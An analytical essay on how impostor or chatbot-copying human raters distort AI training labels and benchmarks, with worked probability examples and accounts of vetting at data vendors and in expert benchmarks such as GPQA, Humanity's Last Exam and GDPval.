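Checking that answers are consistent, as Bell and Gift did with Army careers, becomes less effective for the same reason. Westwood's agent kept its age, income, rent and family consistent throughout a survey. Nobody has shown that it could invent a convincing Army career, but models can describe military ranks and careers in detail, so researchers shouldn't rule it out.

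AI models weaken checks against outside records less than they weaken questions about the job. A chatbot can tell an impostor what a ward nurse does all day, but it can't get the real nurse's hospital to forward a code. To check the work itself, the chatbot company could watch each nurse grade ten answers on a supervised call, then compare those grades with the ones she produces alone. If she misses kinds of errors on the call that she always catches at home, the company has a reason to ask how she works.

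AI help may make some answers more accurate, since a good model may know more about insulin doses than a tired nurse. But about 55% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included help with a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or an evaluation. If the company wants to know whether British nurses find a reply condescending, it needs the nurses' own opinions rather than a model's.

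Raters who consult the same model also stop being independent. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) warns that data produced this way look human but contain systematic distortions from the model. Suppose three nurses each grade an answer and the company accepts the majority view. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong about 3% of the time. If all three copy a model with the same error rate, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time.

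Two of the three are enough to cause this, because two identical votes always outvote the third. The honest nurse will look like the unreliable one whenever she correctly disagrees. If all three copy the model, they will agree every time, and the company may put the model's mistakes into a trusted set because its raters were unanimous.

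## How false attributes pass from rater selection into trusted sets

Projects usually combine several raters' answers to a question into one label. The chatbot company's dataset might record that UK nurses judged an answer safe, but not who voted. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20 datasets with several human labels per item, and seven of them don't show which rater gave which label. If the company publishes its data without this information and later catches an impostor, nobody using the data can remove that person's votes.

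### From the screener to the label

Suppose 60% of the people who pass the company's screener are real nurses. The company picks five people at random from this pool to vote on whether each chatbot answer is safe, and the majority decides the label. Nurses are right 90% of the time. Impostors guess, so they are right 50% of the time. The chance that a randomly chosen rater is right is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

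The label is right if at least three of the five raters are. If their errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely, the chance of this is

0.74⁵ + 5 × 0.74⁴ × 0.26 + 10 × 0.74³ × 0.26² ≈ 0.886

The same formula with 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.991 for a panel of five nurses. Voting helps the mixed panel a lot, since the panel is right 89% of the time and its average member only 74%. But the company will still put about 13 times as many wrong labels in its trusted set as it would with five nurses.

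### Admitting new raters

The company can now use the set to test applicants. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (the 2021 survey) describes it as common practice to mix questions with known answers into ordinary work, or to use them as an entrance test. An applicant agrees with the set when both are right or both are wrong. If the applicant is right with probability a, the set is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, the expected score is

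score = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Against a set made by nurses, a new nurse scores 0.9 × 0.991 + 0.1 × 0.009, or about 89%. Against the company's set, the same nurse scores 0.9 × 0.886 + 0.1 × 0.114, or about 81%. With a pass mark of 85% on a 100-question test, about 93% of nurses would pass using the first set and only 18% using the second. The company would conclude that most of the nurse applicants were unqualified. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same mistake in medicine, where researchers who assume that their reference test is perfect blame every disagreement on the test they are evaluating.

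Lowering the pass mark to 75% would solve most of this problem. About 94% of nurses would then pass, and almost no guessers would, because guessers would still score about 50%. But the company would have to know that its trusted set was flawed, and it can't tell that from the set alone.

Workers may also share the answers to such tests, as they do with screening questions, according to *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014).

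### When impostors copy one source

Now suppose the impostors all copy one source, such as the same chatbot, instead of guessing separately, and that source is right half the time. Each impostor is as accurate as before, but they are all right or all wrong together. The result depends on how many nurses are on the panel.

| Nurses among the five raters | Share of panels | Label right when the source is right | Label right when the source is wrong |
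|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 99.6% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 2 or fewer | 31.7% | 100% | 0% |
| All panels | 100% | 99.8% | 57.5% |

With three nurses and two impostors, for example, the majority rejects a wrong answer from the source only if all three nurses are right, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9%. With three or more impostors, the label always matches the source. Overall, the label is right 99.8% of the time when the source is right and 57.5% of the time when it is wrong. Since the source is right half the time, the label is right about 79% of the time.

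A new nurse now scores 0.9 × 0.786 + 0.1 × 0.214, or about 73%. An applicant who copies the same source agrees with the set in 99.8% of the cases where the source is right. Where the source is wrong, the applicant agrees whenever the set's label is also wrong, which happens in 42.5% of those cases. The applicant's average agreement is 71%.

| How the company made the set | Labels that are right | Score of a new nurse | Score of a guesser | Score of a copier |
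|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters were nurses | 99% | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% were impostors who guessed | 89% | 81% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% were impostors who copied | 79% | 73% | 50% | 71% |

Lowering the pass mark won't help much in this case. At 70% on a 100-question test, about 78% of nurses and 65% of copiers would pass, so the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2. If 60% of the applicants were nurses, about 64% of those admitted would be nurses.

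The test becomes harmful when nurses make up less than about 59% of the original pool, because copiers then score higher than nurses. If half of the pool are nurses, a new nurse scores 66% and a copier 80%. If half of the applicants are genuine and the pass mark is still 70%, only about 20% of those admitted would be nurses. If the company let this group label the next trusted set, that set would consist almost entirely of the source's answers.

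A chatbot would probably be right much more than half the time. If it were right 80% of the time and the share of nurses were still 60%, 91% of the labels would be right. But a copier would score 88% on the test and a nurse 83%, although the nurse is right more often. With a pass mark of 85%, the company would mostly admit copiers.

*Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) used an entrance test in which workers had to label correctly at least six of seven sentences on which an earlier dataset's raters had been unanimous. The researchers later excluded one worker who labelled too quickly and often disagreed with the majority. These precautions were sensible, since most workers in the open round were careless. Nothing suggests that the earlier raters were impostors.

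If impostors in the chatbot company's pool copied a source that is right half the time, choosing unanimous items would raise the share of correct labels from 79% to 97%. It would also make the test easier for copiers, because the label from any unanimous panel that includes a copier must match the source. On a seven-question test with a pass mark of six, about 94% of copiers would pass, compared with 80% of nurses and 6% of guessers. Nurses would probably do better than 80%, because unanimous items tend to be easy.

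### Training and grading models

One trusted set can also be used to check the raters who produce the next. *Play Favorites* (2025), which measures whether AI models used as judges favour their own answers, had three in-house raters score every item. A more experienced team labelled 210 items to check their work, and the raters matched those labels 91% of the time on average. The raters' mean scores then became the reference for the models. Impostors are unlikely on a trained in-house team. But in a project that recruited strangers, a mistake in the labels used to check raters could affect which raters looked accurate, and those raters' mistakes could then affect which models looked accurate.

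Independent errors in a yes/no set lower good models' scores but don't change their expected order. Under the scoring formula, a difference of 10 percentage points between two models shrinks to 10 × (2q − 1) points, where q is the share of labels that are correct. If 89% are correct, the difference is 7.8 points. Models of similar quality therefore take a longer test to tell apart.

Copied errors can make a worse model outscore a better one. Against the trusted set that is 79% right, a perfect model would score 79%. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 61% if its errors are unrelated to those of the chatbot the impostors copied. That chatbot scores 71%, although it is right only half the time.

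Medical researchers have studied this problem for years. In a worked example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of typhoid cases appears to detect 96% when compared with another test that tends to miss the same patients. According to *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with those of the reference test and the other's weren't. A comparison between the copied chatbot and an unrelated model has the same structure.

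Errors do less damage when raters share only some of them. Omar and colleagues test whether a language model can replace a human rater by substituting the model's answer for one human's and measuring how agreement changes. In one simulation, raters who made a mistake chose the same wrong label half the time. Models more accurate than the raters passed 91% of the time without this tendency and every time with it. Less accurate models passed 2% of the time in both cases. The damage is much greater in the nurse example because impostors share every error and make up 40% of the pool.

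A model trained on enough examples can often learn the right answers even if some of the ratings are random guesses, because the guesses follow no pattern. But a source that raters copy from may make the same kind of mistake every time, such as approving insulin doses that are too high, and a model trained on the copied answers can learn to make that mistake too.

### Why high agreement can mislead

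Researchers often don't know the right answers, so they judge labels by how often raters agree, which works badly in the example. Two nurses agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82% of the time. A nurse and an impostor agree 50% of the time, as do two impostors who guess. Two impostors who copy always agree. When impostors copy instead of guessing, agreement between randomly chosen pairs in the pool rises from about 62% to 70%, but the share of correct labels falls from 89% to 79%. In a pool of only copiers, raters would always agree but be right half the time.

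The more mistakes raters share, the more go unnoticed. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two readers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of items, but if the less accurate reader also makes every mistake the more accurate one makes, both are wrong on 5%.

Collecting more opinions can make this worse. Suppose a label is equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone reviews it, and each reviewer is right 90% of the time. If three independent reviewers approve it, the odds that it is right are 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, or 729 to 1. If all three copied one source, the odds stay at 9 to 1, however many more copiers approve it. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods assuming independent judgements can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when a shared bias persists.

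Honest raters can share a bias too. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a judge prefers the longer of two answers, and others approve the choice because they also prefer long answers. Asking another judge with the same preference won't settle the question. Their paper shows that asking for a new label can sometimes help where further reviews of the old one can't. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that some pairs of raters agreed or disagreed more consistently than item difficulty alone could explain.

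Agreement is still useful when most raters are accurate and make different mistakes. Omar and colleagues checked their test on images with known labels, and human raters labeled these images correctly 94% of the time on average. For 44 of the 45 combinations of model and prompting technique they tried, the test's result matched a direct comparison of the model's accuracy with the humans'.

### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

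A majority vote gives an impostor the same weight as a nurse. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, described a way to estimate how accurate each rater is without knowing any of the right answers. They developed it for patient records, where several observers may report the same fact differently. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for viewers' engagement, summarises the procedure:

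1. Use everyone's answers to estimate the most likely label for each item.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these labels to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the procedure meets a stopping rule.

The method estimates each rater's error rate separately for each true label, so it can allow for a rater who catches every unsafe answer but also rejects many safe ones. In the simplest case, where a rater is equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers, a vote's weight is the natural logarithm of a / (1 − a), where a is the rater's accuracy. That is about 2.2 for a nurse who is right 90% of the time and zero for an impostor who guesses. If the company knew these weights exactly, about 95% of its labels would be right, compared with 89% under majority voting. It would need many ratings from each rater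 to estimate the weights well.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the method's key assumption is that raters' answers are independent once the true label is given. Impostors who copy answers violate this assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds that the method also assumes each rater behaves consistently. If a nurse lends her account to a cousin halfway through, that assumption fails, and the method will estimate one set of error rates for two people.

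In one hypothetical case, five raters all label the same items. Three are nurses, and the other two copy a source that is right half the time. The copiers agree on every item, whereas two independent guessers would agree on about half. Under a method that assumes no one copies, the best explanation can be that the copiers are always right and the nurses are guessing. If yes and no are equally common, this false explanation fits the votes better than the true one by a factor of about 1.2 per item on average. These factors multiply, so after several hundred items the evidence for the false explanation would be overwhelming under that method.

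The company might still get the right answer if it starts the procedure from the majority vote, which the three nurses usually win. The procedure may then settle on the true explanation even though the false one fits better. With three copiers and two nurses, the procedure would start from the source's answers.

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model "a simplified version of reality" that has nevertheless proved very useful. Other methods drop the independence assumption. In *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, Song, Liu and Zhang (2021) jointly estimate the raters' accuracy, the true labels and how likely each pair of raters is to have colluded. They count working together, copying others and using several accounts as collusion. Collusion is hard to detect because two experts who are always right also always agree,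 and colluders may copy only some of their answers.

### When the answer depends on the group

So far each item has had one right answer. If the company asks whether a reply sounds condescending, British nurses and British patients may answer differently and both be right. Impostors then distort the comparison between groups.

Suppose 60% of real nurses and 40% of real patients find a reply condescending, but 40% of the people in each group are impostors who answer at random. The company will record 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50%, or 56%, for nurses and 44% for patients, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

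Impostors can also create a gap between groups that actually agree. Suppose 40% of real nurses and 40% of patients find the reply condescending, and only the better-paid nurse group contains impostors. If the impostors think nurses are easily offended and 80% of the impostors say yes, the company will record 56% for nurses and 40% for patients. The men who posed as women in the phone-case study seem to have relied on a stereotype similarly.

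Combining everyone's votes can hide a real difference between groups even if every rater is honest. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that judged like the smaller of two groups rarely passed their test when the larger group dominated the pool. They therefore suggest testing each group separately if a project is meant to represent them all. They tried this on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when tested against the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Two of the others failed narrowly, and only among the 22 Latinx raters.

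A test within a group this small depends heavily on whether the raters in it really belong there. If five of the 22 had falsely claimed to be Latinx, they would have supplied nearly a quarter of the group's labels. There is no evidence that this happened, but Pew's surveys suggest that bogus respondents claim to be Hispanic unusually often.

False differences can also arise without any false claims. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) found an apparent link between being Hindu and how raters judged posts with many slang words, misspellings and non-Latin characters. The link seems to have arisen because more Hindu raters happened to receive such posts and tended to rate them as not hateful.

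### Do raters' backgrounds matter much?

If people's backgrounds barely affect how they label, false claims about background may do little harm. Several recent studies give this objection real support.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict how individual raters would label a text. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 labels for offensiveness, politeness, safety, sentiment and intimacy from 2,614 raters in the United States. For raters whose other labels were in the training data, information about age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but a rater ID number improved them much more. Neither helped noticeably with new raters. The attributes had helped mainly with people whose combination of attributes was unique, which suggests that the model had used them to identify individuals.

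Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets of harmful language, allowing for differences in how strict raters are. In the two datasets they analysed as a whole, no rater attribute had a clear effect by itself. One of these datasets came from *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), in which Pei and Jurgens had found that background did matter. Maurer and colleagues think their results may differ because they allowed for each rater's individual tendencies.

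*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in three datasets, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same item.

Such a small share of the variation can correspond to a large difference between groups. If two groups are the same size, and 62% of one and 38% of the other find a joke offensive, group membership explains only about 6% of the variation, because people within each group disagree so much. A company that wanted to know how the two groups react would still care about the 24-point gap.

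Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they gave language models information about raters' backgrounds. The models barely improved at predicting one person's label, but for models prompted without further training, the error in predicting the overall judgement of an item fell by about a third. Averaging over n people divides the random part of the variance by n but leaves consistent differences between groups.

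The objection is therefore strongest when a project combines everyone's labels, the task doesn't concern any particular group, and the impostor answers honestly. If a 45-year-old claims to be 25 and rates the politeness of emails as carefully as anyone else, their labels will probably be about as good as a real 25-year-old's.

It works much less well when a project reports results by group, or when the items concern the group itself. Maurer and colleagues found signs that women may rate posts containing slurs about prostitution as more harmful than other raters do. A false claim to be a woman might matter on these posts even if it makes no difference on most others. Impostors may also answer as they imagine the group would, and studies of sincere raters can't measure how much harm that does.

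The objection doesn't apply to expertise, because these studies mainly tested whether age, gender, race and similar attributes affect subjective judgements, not whether someone without medical training can spot a wrong insulin dose. The damage in the five-rater example comes from the difference in accuracy between raters who are right 90% of the time and raters who are right 50% of the time.

The studies also rely on what raters said about themselves. In one large toxicity dataset, some raters gave conflicting details at different times, such as two age groups. Orlikowski and colleagues, in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), used each rater's most frequent answer because they couldn't tell mistakes from real changes. Maurer and colleagues removed accounts whose conflicting details might mean several people were using them. Neither approach would catch a rater who lied consistently.

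Such lies could make a real effect look small. If a fifth of the people in each of two equally large groups belonged to the other, the measured gap would be only 60% of the true one. The share of variation explained depends on the square of the gap, so a true share of about 17% would appear as 6.2%. There is no evidence that false claims were this common in these datasets, and impostors who exaggerated would have made the effect look larger instead. Researchers could find out which happened only by repeating the comparison with raters whose attributes had been checked.

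## What AI developers and benchmark authors check about their raters

To judge how much raters' false claims about themselves might have affected a dataset, a reader needs to know how its authors found out who the raters were. Often the reader can look for this only in the paper that describes the dataset.

### What papers report

Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers published at six leading NLP venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 phrases, such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". They then had an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fill in a 26-entry form for every rating task in the papers they found. To test the model, the team filled in the same form by hand for 72 tasks from 41 other papers, with at least two people reading each paper. The model matched the team's final answers 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79%).

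| What the paper reported about its raters | Share of tasks, 2018–2021 | Share of tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where they were recruited | 87% | 92% |
| Education or field of study | 22% | 47% |
| Language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| Training for the task | 13% | 21% |
| Country of residence | 12% | 15% |
| Gender | 1% | 8% |
| Age | 1% | 7% |
| Country of birth | 0.5% | 3% |

Some of these gaps are harmless, since a rater's age hardly matters when the task is to mark the verbs in a sentence. Age can matter for tasks about hate speech or humour, but papers on such subjects didn't report more about their raters overall than other papers did, and fewer than 35% of them stated whether the raters were native speakers. The true reporting rates across the field may be lower, because the search favoured papers that mention their human raters prominently.

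Papers described the raters' expertise for 1,245 of 1,606 tasks, or 78%, excluding the 1,061 tasks that the model classed as needing no special knowledge. Counting those tasks as reported raises the rate to 86.5%, which makes expertise look better covered. The 78% is approximate because expertise was one of the hardest entries to fill in. Two people reading the same paper chose the same expertise level only 52% of the time.

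None of the 26 entries records whether anyone verified a rater's credentials, so the audit can't show how often researchers do this. The model also had to mark education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts, because the audit's rules took that label to imply that somebody had assessed their qualifications. The audit found education reported for 1,064 tasks and highly expert raters for 855. If the model always followed the rule, up to 855 of the 1,064 reports of education could be based only on a description of the raters as experts.

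Papers that use raters to evaluate a model's output are less likely to report how the raters were recruited, trained and paid than papers that use raters to build a dataset. This is a problem for benchmarks, because a reader may learn that experts preferred one model to another but find little information about the experts.

The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs most of these conferences, introduced a checklist in 2022 that asks authors to consider their data and how people labelled it. Reporting was already improving, and it improved more slowly afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist caused a substantial immediate improvement. They also warn that papers may leave out steps the researchers took. For example, a team may check every rater's degree and never mention it.

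### How data vendors vet experts

When a developer hires raters through a vendor, the vendor usually decides whom to accept. The pay can be high enough to make lying worthwhile. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The flu-shot experiment found no clear difference in lying between payments of $5 and $20, so the number of impostors may not rise in proportion to the pay. But an impostor who went undetected for one eight-hour day at that rate would earn $3,200, which could justify a lot of preparation.

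Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next*, a 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, describes Mercor's hiring process from the workers' side. 凤凰网 published a Chinese translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce AI training data. One of them, whom he calls Katya, had worked in content marketing. Mercor's site prompted her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI named Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later she received an offer. To accept it, she had to sign a contract, go through a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

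The interview shows whether an applicant can talk convincingly about the career on the résumé, but the applicant wrote the résumé and can prepare for questions about it. An impostor could also read answers from a chatbot on a second screen. A recording of the interview would still be useful for account binding if somebody later compared the face in it with the face of the person doing the work.

A "background check" can be a search of criminal records, a call to a university to confirm a degree, or something else. A criminal records search would not show whether an applicant has a law degree, so a client who wants to rely on the check needs to know which records the vendor consulted.

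Vendors may also give people work that has little to do with the skills they were hired for. Katya's first project was close to her old job: she wrote sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and criteria for judging answers. After the client cancelled it, Mercor offered her another project, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. In that project she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Mercor would have learned little about how well she could judge these conversations by confirming her marketing experience.

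The monitoring software comes closest to checking who does the work and how. A program called Insightful timed another Mercor worker, Chris, to the second, recorded what he did on his computer, and asked whether he was still working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. Dzieza reports that data companies think they need such software to record hours and stop workers from using AI.

The software, Insightful, can't record anything while it is switched off. One retail specialist had to write requests that would defeat an AI model, and the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned Insightful off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written. Even if she was exactly the expert the client wanted, the client received work that was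 partly a chatbot's.

Chris sometimes switched the software off to read instructions and finish tasks unpaid, so that his recorded times would look faster. A vendor therefore can't assume that a worker who turns the software off is cheating.

Outsiders have few ways to learn which checks a vendor ran. Workers on these projects know the customer only as "the client", and their contracts forbid them to name it if they learn who it is. The client may know only what the vendor reports about the workers.

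Thoroughly checking the credentials that companies advertise would take a lot of work. Scale AI has claimed to have more than 700,000 people with master's degrees, doctorates or college degrees. Even if confirming each degree took only three minutes, the time it takes to search a public register, checking them all would require 35,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work for one person. A large company could pay for that, but a client has good reason to ask whether it did.

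### The "Bulba Experts" programme

The most detailed public account of experts whom nobody seems to have checked also concerns Scale AI. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises a 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme that helped train Google's AI systems. Experts in the relevant fields were supposed to staff it.

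According to the documents, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. This included gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning generated with GPT. Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid because there were too many to catch. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN.

A former contributor said that the work often called for advanced degrees that many workers lacked. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said that clients required certain degrees for some projects but nobody verified them. "There were no background checks whatsoever," the manager told Inc. The manager also recalled receiving 800 spammers at once from the team that assigned workers to projects.

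A Scale spokesperson said that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before customers received anything. In the reply Landymore quotes, the spokesperson didn't say whether anyone checked degrees.

The evidence of spam is stronger than the evidence of unchecked degrees, because the company's own documents describe the spam. The account of unchecked degrees comes from former workers, who may have seen only part of the programme.

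Removing spam would not have removed everyone without the required degree. Suppose a project receives 1,000 answers: 600 from qualified people, 200 that are gibberish and 200 that sound plausible but come from people without the degree. If reviewers remove 90% of the gibberish and 10% of the plausible but unqualified answers, the company could truthfully report that it had removed nearly all the spam, but 180 of the 800 answers the client gets (23%) would be plausible ones from unqualified people.

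Scale's other measures were also poorly suited to detecting false credentials. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This would exclude a Kenyan chemistry professor but not an unqualified person in a permitted country. An excluded worker could also try to buy an account registered elsewhere, since AlgorithmWatch found people selling them. Supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT, which could at best detect text written by a chatbot.

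A vendor can also hire genuine experts and then give the work to other people. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a polemical essay by the sociologist Antonio Casilli on casilli.fr, cites a year-long investigation by the news outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified people hired as "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. Casilli argues that the experts served mainly to attract investors. A client who checked the degrees of everyone such a vendor had hired could find them all genuine and still receive labels made by other people.

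Neither account measures the effect on Google's models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the bad work reached Google or what share of it came from people without the required degrees.

### How expert benchmarks establish expertise

Benchmark authors usually describe their experts in more detail than vendors do. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests reasoning on university-level problems, used 17 reviewers and describes them as fluent in English and educated to master's level or above. This clearly describes the reviewers' claimed attributes, but a degree requirement can involve anything from asking reviewers to tick a box to having the university confirm the degree.

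OpenAI's HealthBench presents the same problem on a larger scale. The 262 physicians who helped build it wrote the criteria that an AI grader uses to score a model's answers, so an impostor among them could have changed what counts as good medical advice. Verifying them all would mean checking registers in dozens of countries and confirming that each applicant was the person listed. The numbers of physicians and countries don't show whether anyone did this. For part of the benchmark, OpenAI used only criteria that several physicians had agreed on, which limits the damage one impostor could do.

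Three other benchmarks established expertise in different ways. GPQA (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects. GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can produce the kind of work that professionals in 44 occupations are paid for.

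| Benchmark | Who wrote the questions or tasks | Evidence of their expertise | Who reviewed the questions or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | People who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one, hired through the freelancing site Upwork | Stated degrees, and a comparison of how experts and outsiders performed | Experts in the same field and skilled people from other fields, who tried to answer them |
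| Humanity's Last Exam | Academics and other specialists who answered an open call | Published names and affiliations | Several graduate-level reviewers, then the organisers and expert reviewers, then the public |
| GDPval | Professionals with at least four years' experience and 14 on average | Résumé, video interview, background check, training and a quiz | At least three people per task, and five on average |

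GPQA has the best evidence that its experts, as a group, knew more than outsiders. Experts who hadn't written a question answered it correctly 65% of the time. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, although they could search the web and spent an average of over half an hour on each question. Guessing would have given 25%, since each question had four options. If many of the supposed experts had been impostors, the gap between the two groups would probably have been much smaller.

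At those rates, about 95% of the experts and 10% of the outsiders would have passed an entrance test of 20 such questions with a pass mark of 10, for a likelihood ratio of about 9. The test would have taken the outsiders at least ten hours, which is too long for most projects. It would also fail today because AI models now outscore the experts on GPQA, so an impostor could pass by asking a chatbot.

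The result is less informative about any one expert. A person who got 8 of 20 questions right could be a real chemist whose speciality the questions didn't cover, or an outsider who searched well. The result also doesn't establish that the reference answers are right, because the experts disagreed with about a third of them. Excluding clear mistakes that the experts recognised in hindsight raised their score to 74%.

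GDPval used more checks before people could take part. Its professionals needed a strong record of recognition, promotion and management, and had to pass every step listed in the table. They also based the tasks on real work they had done. This is harder to fake than answers to questions about a profession, because a fake accountant would have to produce a convincing set of accounts and the request that led to them. People from the same occupation then judged whether the task was realistic.

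The paper's account of recruitment doesn't specify what the background check covered, or whether OpenAI or one of the vendors named in its acknowledgments carried it out. It lists dozens of the experts' past employers, including Goldman Sachs and Massachusetts General Hospital, but not which expert worked where. The published tasks don't show this either, because they omit information that could identify the experts who wrote them. This protects the experts' privacy, but outsiders have to trust whoever did the check.

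A grader's false claim of experience could affect GDPval's results more directly than a task writer's. For 220 of the tasks, additional experts in each occupation compared finished work from people and from AI models without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, but this doesn't show whether any of them lacked the experience they claimed, because they considered style and layout as well as accuracy, and real accountants can disagree about how a spreadsheet should look.

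Humanity's Last Exam relied more on openness. It listed hundreds of contributors by name with their affiliations, so a university could object if it saw a stranger listed among its staff. Contributors could win prize money, and co-authorship gave them a reason to use their real names. But a real name doesn't establish expertise in the subject of a question, since a mathematician at a well-known university could submit a question about Roman law.

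The reviewers mainly judged the questions. Their guide suggested spending three to five minutes on each one and told them to answer "Unsure" if the submitter seemed suspicious. A reviewer who knows the subject can often tell in that time whether a question is clear, but confirming an answer at the frontier of organic chemistry could take a day. The reviewers of *Classroom Final Exam* spent 945 hours and kept 449 questions, about two hours per question, though some of that time went to revising questions and rejecting others.

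### Datasets that choose raters by country

Reviewing answers works even less well when the question is what people in a particular country think. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built PRISM to study how preferences about chatbots differ between people. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then talked with 21 AI models and scored the replies.

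Participants' survey answers about their backgrounds are claims. If the platform checked passports, that would support participants' claims about their nationality but not, for example, their religion. A reviewer also can't find impostors by looking for wrong scores, because a Spaniard who claims to be Chilean may still rate replies sincerely.

The error could be large for some countries even if false claims were rare overall. PRISM has an average of 20 participants per country, but most countries have far fewer because the US and UK samples are large. If two of a country's ten participants had lied about being from there, they would supply a fifth of its scores. There is no public evidence that this happened, and participants had less reason to lie about their country because the study accepted people from so many.

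Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a project by Haber and colleagues (2023) as an example of thorough reporting. Haber and colleagues hired 14 people through Upwork to label 15,000 online comments from Singapore, mainly for whether each comment attacked somebody. They tested applicants on example questions, then trained those they hired. They used a short survey to collect the raters' nationality, ethnicity, age, gender and languages. Eleven raters said they were Indonesian, two said Malaysian and one declined to answer.

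The researchers therefore tested the skill they needed and relied on raters' own answers for the rest. This was reasonable because they told raters to follow detailed guidelines and ignore their personal beliefs. A rater who applied the guidelines correctly would be useful whatever their nationality. The work could also expose some false claims about language, since raters had to identify the language of every comment. Someone who couldn't read Indonesian would often have disagreed with the 12 raters who described themselves as native or near-native speakers.

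All three raters of a comment agreed on whether it was an attack only 49% of the time. Honest people often disagree about insults, so this low agreement isn't evidence that raters lied about their nationalities. If the researchers had wanted to know what Singaporeans find offensive, the bigger problem would have been that no rater claimed to be from Singapore. Readers can see this only because the paper reports the raters' nationalities.

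### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Questions with a single right answer are easier to audit. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its AI agent searched the research literature, and human experts checked a sample of the results. FutureHouse estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the reference answers.

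One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it, which lasted less than a thousandth of a second, and calculations suggest it would be a solid at room temperature. The answer is doubtful because the question is a trick. Checking the author's degree wouldn't have prevented that, because whoever wrote the question knew some unusual chemistry.

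The benchmark's organisers responded with their own expert review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and the reviewers disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since FutureHouse looked for contradictions in published research and the organisers counted disagreement among experts. Phan and colleagues had already invited the public to report problems after the benchmark's release, and the organisers have since added HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

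Even if the lower figure is right and 18% of the reference answers in a subject are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 82%. A model that scores 90% must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it makes the same mistakes as the question writers or saw the answers in training.

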